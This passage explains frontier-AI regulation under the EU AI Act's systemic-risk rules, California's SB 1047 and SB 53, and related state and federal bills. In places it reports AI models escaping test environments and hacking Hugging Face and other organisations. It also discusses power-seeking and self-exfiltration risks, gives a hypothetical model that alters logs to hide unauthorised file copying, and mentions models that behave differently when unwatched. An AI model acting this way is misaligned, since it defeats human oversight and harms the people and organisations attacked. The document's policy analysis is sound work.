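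The defence of the Act is that its tests are meant to be temporary. Under Recital 111, the "initial" threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. This is much quicker than amending the Act, which took more than three years to pass. The Commission can also designate the dangerous small model in Carey's example as posing systemic risk without waiting for a new threshold, and the provider of the harmless large model can contest its classification.

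A delegated act cannot alter an essential element of a law, as Carey explains, so the Commission can revise the threshold and the annex but could hardly rewrite the definition in Article 3(65). That seems a sensible division, since it leaves elected legislators to decide which interests deserve protection and officials with scientific advice to decide how to recognise the models that threaten those interests.

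The content is only partly left to companies. The consultation on the code had more than a thousand participants, including academics and civil society groups, and recital 110, which no company wrote, gives them a starting point. Companies still know their own models best, so they will have the most influence on the technical questions that outsiders find hardest to check. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for formal standards on general-purpose models, so the code remains the main source of detail.

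The better criticism is that the Commission has made little use of its power to update. On 27 July 2026, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25, and that year's amendments to the AI Act had not changed it. Enforcement began six days later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Carey counted about 25 models above the threshold in 2025. If compute kept growing at the rate he cites, the leading models of mid-2026 used tens of times more than those of December 2023. An unchanged threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near "the most advanced". It could also miss capable models, if Kutterer's prediction that smaller models would overtake larger ones is right. Developers of outdated models can contest their classification, but a capable model below 10^25 is covered only if the Commission notices it and acts.

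## What must a company do once its model carries "systemic risk"?

Since August 2025, a company whose model the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk has had four duties under Article 55, in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. It must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model may pose in the EU;
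- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

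Article 55 does not specify which risks to look for or how much risk is too much. For that, companies can turn to the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote over nine months and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on these duties, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments and a long appendix on what counts as a systemic risk.

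### From five interests to four dangers

Appendix 1 starts with the five interests named in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole, and treats a threat to each as a type of risk. A company uses these five types to list the risks its model might pose, and almost any large harm can get onto the list at this stage. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, breaches of privacy, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare".

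To count as systemic, a risk on the list needs three essential characteristics, all taken from the same definition: a specific link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread along the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgment:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can strike faster than people can respond;
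- it can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Chain reactions are central to systemic risk in finance, and permanence is central to Bostrom's existential risk, but in the code they are only contributing factors in whether a risk is systemic. A company can't dismiss a risk just because people could repair the damage, and permanent damage alone doesn't make a risk systemic. The appendix doesn't give a number of deaths or a sum of money that would make a risk systemic.

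Whatever a company concludes from this exercise, it must always assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model might make an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model might enable large and sophisticated computer attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
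- **Harmful manipulation.** The model might help someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The code is blunt about loss of control. It lists "power-seeking behaviour" and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. Negotiators at Bletchley, who unlike the code's drafters needed 28 governments to agree, had removed a passage about AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

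### What happened to fundamental rights

The four mandatory risks were settled before the final version. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission that relied on the third draft, lists the same four. Carey objected to that draft because it had moved risks to fundamental rights from the mandatory list to an optional one.

The final text partly meets this objection. Companies must consider discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they compile their list, but they can then drop any of these risks that lacks one of the three essential characteristics. For example, a company can easily argue that biased output is not "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because much smaller models are biased too. It cannot use this argument to avoid assessing the four specified risks, so risks to fundamental rights are much easier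 to leave out.

Two of the mandatory risks seem to have become broader. In Vanschoren's summary of the third draft, loss of control mattered because it could lead to "large-scale safety or security threats", and manipulation had to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final description of loss of control has no such condition. Manipulation now also covers attempts to influence a few powerful people, so a model that helped someone deceive a handful of finance ministers could pose this risk.

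The Act itself still protects fundamental rights. When enforcement began in 2026, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed threats to those rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

### The company sets its own limits

For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". The company then compares the result with limits that it has itself chosen and justified.

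For the four specified risks, the limits must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can bypass safeguards.

Under the code, if a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing to develop, release or use the model. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on sale. The company initially decides whether this rule applies, and must justify its decision to the AI Office in a report, normally by the day of release. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

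The security commitment is more concrete. Companies must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also plan for insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because there would be little reason to steal it.

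Self-assessment is the weakest part of this arrangement. In autumn 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check, for example, how much compute a company used and what its tests found. Outside evaluators already have a role under the code, but if the regulator cannot repeat a test, it still has to trust whoever ran it.

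Employees could provide another check. Under the code, one sign of a healthy "risk culture" is that a company does not retaliate against someone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. This is much weaker than a legal right. The code's chairs acknowledged gaps in existing legal protection and recommended a dedicated reporting channel. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool, though a reporting channel alone cannot prevent a dismissal.

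### One death is enough for a report

The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Deadline | Incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
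| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

A company has more time to report a death than a computer breach. This makes sense if the deadlines are meant to help authorities limit the damage, since a failing power grid or an escaped model can go on causing harm while they wait for the report. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

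A company must report the harm even if its model led to it only indirectly, or if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to it. A user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could therefore qualify. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

A single death is far smaller than the dangers that bring a model under these rules, such as a chain reaction that could harm a whole city. Legislators used "systemic risk" to select a few models for close supervision. The threshold for reporting is lower because supervisors can learn from small failures long before a large one happens. Under the code, companies should also study near misses, where a reportable incident could have happened but didn't.

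The label can therefore determine whether a developer must report a particular incident. Suppose two chatbots contribute to similar deaths, and only one runs on a model with systemic risk. That model's developer has to report the death under Article 55, while the other model's developer does not, though it may have a duty under separate rules, such as those for high-risk systems.

### Rules written for 5 to 15 companies

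The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting published a statement with the chapter. They said they had written the rules assuming that only "about 5-15 providers" would have to follow them, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They wrote that the threshold of 10^25 operations might have been right when the Act passed, but might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

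The counts of fifteen providers and hundreds of models are not directly comparable, because one provider can have many models. The code reduces the burden for a provider with several models. If a new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full procedure, the company can skip some steps, such as the six-monthly updates. But the company must know the earlier model well, which is much easier if it built that model itself, so a newcomer with an unremarkable model above the threshold would benefit least.

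The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, add tests that do not depend on compute, or give companies a quick way to contest the label. It could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. The Commission has since explained how companies can contest the label, but by late July 2026 it had not changed the threshold.

The Commission has at least paid for research on the question. Vanschoren's study is one of six that outside experts produced for its research service, and others cover compute thresholds and how to identify high-impact capabilities. Vanschoren proposes combining tests of what a model can do with tests of whether it behaves harmfully. A model below the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable one may pose little danger. The tests for harmful behaviour are less mature, though, and a skilled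 attacker may get round them.

The chairs also wanted more staff and supported a proposal for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

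In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the AI Act (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). When the panel raises an alert about a model, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and request changes (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). But the panel's members are part-time advisers and can't replace inspectors, especially if the number of models grows as the chairs expected.

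### Who signed, and what signing is worth

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Euronews (2025)). Anthropic also signed. Many of the companies on the European Commission's list are much smaller, and the safety chapter applies to them only if they build a model with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI complained of "overreach" but signed the safety chapter, so it evidently did not object to the rules on the gravest risks. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies.

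A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has all the duties in Article 55, but it must show in some other way that it meets them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This promise of lighter treatment puts pressure on companies to sign, but the American government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing them to, since Meta refused and can still sell its models in Europe.

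### Powers and fines

The duties carried no penalties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

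The Commission can also keep a model off the European market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Extreme" was his own description, and the Act sets no number of deaths as a threshold for these measures.

The EU's effort to simplify its digital laws did not delay any of this. Under the AI Omnibus, the amending law of 2026, certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028 (Xinhua). Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, began on schedule.

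### The first test

The first difficult case began before the Commission had these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

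Nobody died in either incident, so a test based on a large number of deaths would have missed both. The incidents fit two of the code's four specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence, and a serious cyberattack is among the incidents that must be reported within five days. Benifei's complaint implies that the EU had received no such report before the blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models had systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether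 they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on what the European Commission called "incidents of loss of control of models".

The companies may have a strong legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

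The Commission may instead argue that risk assessment failed during internal research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. This argument would be easier to sustain if the company later released the model or a closely related one, because the pre-release assessment should take earlier incidents into account. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a laboratory, the EU has little power over loss of control at the stage when developers are most likely to discover it.

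Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Two days later, no case was open. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

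## How did California turn "catastrophic" into a number?

Unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a number of deaths and a sum of money. Legislators needed two attempts to make it law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53, which defines the danger more precisely and requires much less of companies.

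### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first relied on the term "critical harm", for which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four possibilities:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
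- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill gave a figure for damage but not for deaths. It did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The last item allowed for dangers that nobody had foreseen, but made the term vaguer.

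The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause critical harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before training it, then assess whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and companies would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents.

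The state's Attorney General could have sued for damages and asked a court to order a violation stopped. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million.

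In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill selecting models by their size and cost, but not to any of these harm thresholds. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

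SB 53 does little to address the complaint about size. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted the veto message against the bill for this reason. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he cared less about how the law selected models than about what it required of their developers.

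### From an expert report to a new bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust but verify". It called for companies to disclose how they manage risk, and for incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection and outside assessments.

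SB 53 already existed by then as a narrower bill. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was adding disclosure duties based on the report. The amended bill also replaced its main term, "critical risk", with "catastrophic risk", as Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, noted in its letter of opposition. Wiener's announcement does not discuss the choice of word, but Newsom had used the phrase "catastrophic harm" in his veto message.

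The experts had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. This advice helps explain why SB 53 excludes information that is available elsewhere. None of the passages that legislative staff quoted from the experts' report contains a death toll, so the advice doesn't explain the one in SB 53.

### Why 50 and not 100?

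The bill's first figure was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. That figure appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The same document sets out amendments that Wiener had accepted, and its marked-up text replaces "100" with "50". The committee explains its larger amendments at length, but lists this one among "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" without giving a reason. The committee's second analysis, from September, also gives 50 without explanation.

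The lower number was more likely part of an effort to make the bill stricter than something Wiener got in return for concessions elsewhere, but the analyses do not confirm this. The number fell in July, when the committee was strengthening the bill and had just added compulsory audits. Most of the concessions to industry came later, in amendments of 5 September.

The change matters only for disasters with between 51 and 100 victims, such as a gas attack on a crowded station. An engineered pandemic would pass both thresholds. Other changes to the wording had a much larger effect on what the law covers.

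| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously hurt | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks that count | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |
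| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 30% of the cost of training compute | Left blank | $1 million per violation |

A model that helped a criminal gang attack a power grid could have posed a catastrophic risk under the July wording. The attack counts under the signed law only if the model carries it out without meaningful supervision. The legislature also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which had covered harm that builds up over several events.

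Even the stated reason for the law became more cautious. The July bill cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the final version cited only "concern" that it could.

### The definition, and an example

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, reproduces the signed text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The law doesn't set a minimum probability or explain "material". The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm, but a trivial contribution is not enough.

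The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. The committee's summaries mention only deaths, but 51 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, which might include data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

The harm must result from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

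The law then excludes three sources of risk: information that people can find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. They estimate that a release in a railway station would kill 10 people and seriously injure 60. Help with a chemical weapon is on the law's list, and the release would be a single incident with 70 victims, which is above the threshold of 50. If an amateur could not make the agent without the model, the model's contribution is material. The risk is also foreseeable, because the testers identified it. The company therefore has a catastrophic risk to deal with, even though no attack has taken place.

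If an ordinary chemistry book contains much the same instructions, the first exclusion applies and the risk no longer counts. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot, because the source must be something other than a foundation model. Otherwise each company could excuse its own model by showing that the same information is available from a competitor's.

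If a gang uses the model to attack hospital computers and causes $2 billion in damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition. The damage is large enough, but people directed the attack and the model did not evade anyone's control.

The figures are likely to last. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it isn't required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Unlike the $500 million threshold in SB 1047, the $1 billion threshold doesn't rise with inflation, so it will slowly become easier to reach.

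### What depends on the term

Training compute, rather than the definition of catastrophic risk, determines which companies the law covers. The EU also uses training compute, but California's threshold is ten times higher. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must then report on catastrophic risk.

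| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following the framework |
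| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Also run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties from the Attorney General | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large company must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model could evade the company's oversight. The company sends summaries of these internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters, and they stay confidential.

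The law sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The company's framework must describe how it reviews its assessments before a release, but the company decides what result would be too dangerous. The early July bill explicitly allowed a developer to release a model that would pose a catastrophic risk as long as it published its reasons, which the final law does not require.

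However, a company breaks the law if its framework rules out releasing a model with a certain capability and it releases one anyway. The company can change the framework first, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The public may therefore learn of a weaker limit only after the company has released a model under it.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear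 and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

This protection is strong but covers few people. In July the bill still covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. According to the September analysis, outside testers and auditors lost their protection, although they may be the first to find a dangerous capability. Industry groups had argued that a wider rule would invite abuse and endanger trade secrets. Other employees can still rely on California's general law, which protects reports of legal violations. But the Governor's experts had pointed out that releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law.

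The new rules protect disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on social media. This part of SB 53 therefore doesn't help someone who warns the public that AI may cause human extinction, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. It does protect a safety researcher who tells the state about one of the narrower dangers the law defines.

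### Incidents below the threshold

Like the EU's code, SB 53 does not limit reports to the largest disasters. Companies must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred. The other three can be much smaller:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
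- a company loses control of a frontier model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last of these requires no injury. For example, if a model working on its developer's own software copied files without permission and then altered the logs to hide this, the company would have to report the deception, provided it made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would not have to report the same behavior in a test designed to provoke deception. This exception spares companies from reporting every successful safety test, a requirement that might discourage testing.

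Companies must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also submit reports.

The term still excludes many incidents. A user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could be reportable under the EU's code, but it would not normally qualify in California because it would not normally involve stolen weights or a loss of control. The early July bill was broader here as well, covering any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The September analysis lists the new requirement of actual harm among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

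### Is disclosure enough?

Critics say that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions without requiring any in particular. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argues that the legislature traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. The Assembly committee had raised part of this criticism in July, when it compared companies that assess themselves to students who mark their own exams. The committee added yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but by September the bill no longer included the audits, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

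Anthropic gave the main argument for the bill. It said leading companies already published safety policies, but competition could give them "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Once every large developer has to publish and follow a framework, a company can't gain an advantage by quietly dropping its promises. The bill also penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

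This is a change from a voluntary policy, which a company could ignore without legal penalty. But it also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because the Attorney General can test whether a company kept to an exact limit but can test very little in a promise to "consider" results. A $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, while the EU's maximum is 3 per cent. Industry groups objected that even this sum was excessive for a paperwork error. For the largest developers, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

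The law also depends on somebody discovering a false statement. Without audits, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, outside researchers and what companies choose to tell it.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the public still knows little about what companies have reported. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries every year, but the first are not due until January 2027. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53.

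*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law would be hard to apply to the hack because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if that causes death or injury, and the hack caused neither.

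Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report a model that acted on its own initiative if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not meet that condition, but it could not have relied on the fact that no one was injured. The early July version of SB 53 might also have covered the hack if the hack damaged property.

Opinion then shifted towards stricter rules. In August OpenAI itself called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November the Governor of California announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards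 and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Cuéllar and others expect California's decisions about how to implement SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares SB 53 with the laws on safety frameworks and incident reports that New York and Illinois later enacted.

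## When does a "catastrophic risk" let a government stop a model?

In October 2023, almost two years before SB 53 became law, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that described the gravest dangers without numbers. It singled out models good at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Such a model might make it much easier for amateurs to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. SB 53 lists much the same dangers.

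Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government on their training runs, security and safety tests. Because the reporting threshold was based on computation, officials didn't have to prove that a particular model posed a serious risk, but the order didn't let them stop a model. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the states took over regulation.

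### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act uses "catastrophic risk" and California's figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and it drops the ban on release. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does, and takes effect in January 2027. The amendments halved the number of victims in the threshold but also made its consequences milder, and companies have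 little reason to fight over a threshold that only determines what they must write about.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which its legislature passed shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the three states as moving towards a common baseline, which OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt nationally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, however, finds that states still disagree on key definitions and on who should be covered, and warns that such details have often blocked legislation.

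### California's definition reaches Congress

The federal draft was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covered subjects from data centres to AI education and would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

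The bill has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved that summer had reached a full House vote. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, so the details below come from the July text and may change.

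Its definition of catastrophic risk largely matches California's word for word, including the two figures and the rule that a fall in share value is not property damage. The main changes are in the kinds of help that count and the incidents that companies must report.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, and "cyber" weapons |
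| Kind of help that counts | "Expert-level" | "Not publicly available" |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |

Adding "cyber" closes a gap in California's definition. If a model gave a criminal gang help with malicious software, and the gang couldn't have gotten that help elsewhere, the case could count as a catastrophic risk even though people directed the attack. But the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, and many programs that break into computers are also ordinary tools for testing their security.

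The new federal test for help is looser than California's because the help need not be "expert-level", but tighter because it must be "not publicly available". For example, a model that works out why an amateur's experiment keeps failing may use only what a good student knows. The federal wording would still cover that help more easily than California's, because no book contains advice for that particular experiment.

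However, the wording may reopen a loophole that California had closed. Both texts exclude information only if a source other than a foundation model also provides it. The federal bill's clause on weapons repeats the phrase "not publicly available" without that condition. A company could argue that its chatbot's help is publicly available because a rival's chatbot gives the same help. A court might reject this argument because it would make the exclusion's condition nearly pointless, but the drafters could rule it out with a few words.

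The rules on incidents would also cover cases like the Hugging Face hack, since a developer must report any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the pressure this puts on companies but warns that fewer reports could mean either that a company has trained its model not to attempt escapes or that it has ended up with a model that attempts them only when nobody is watching.

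### Weighing a catastrophe against benefits

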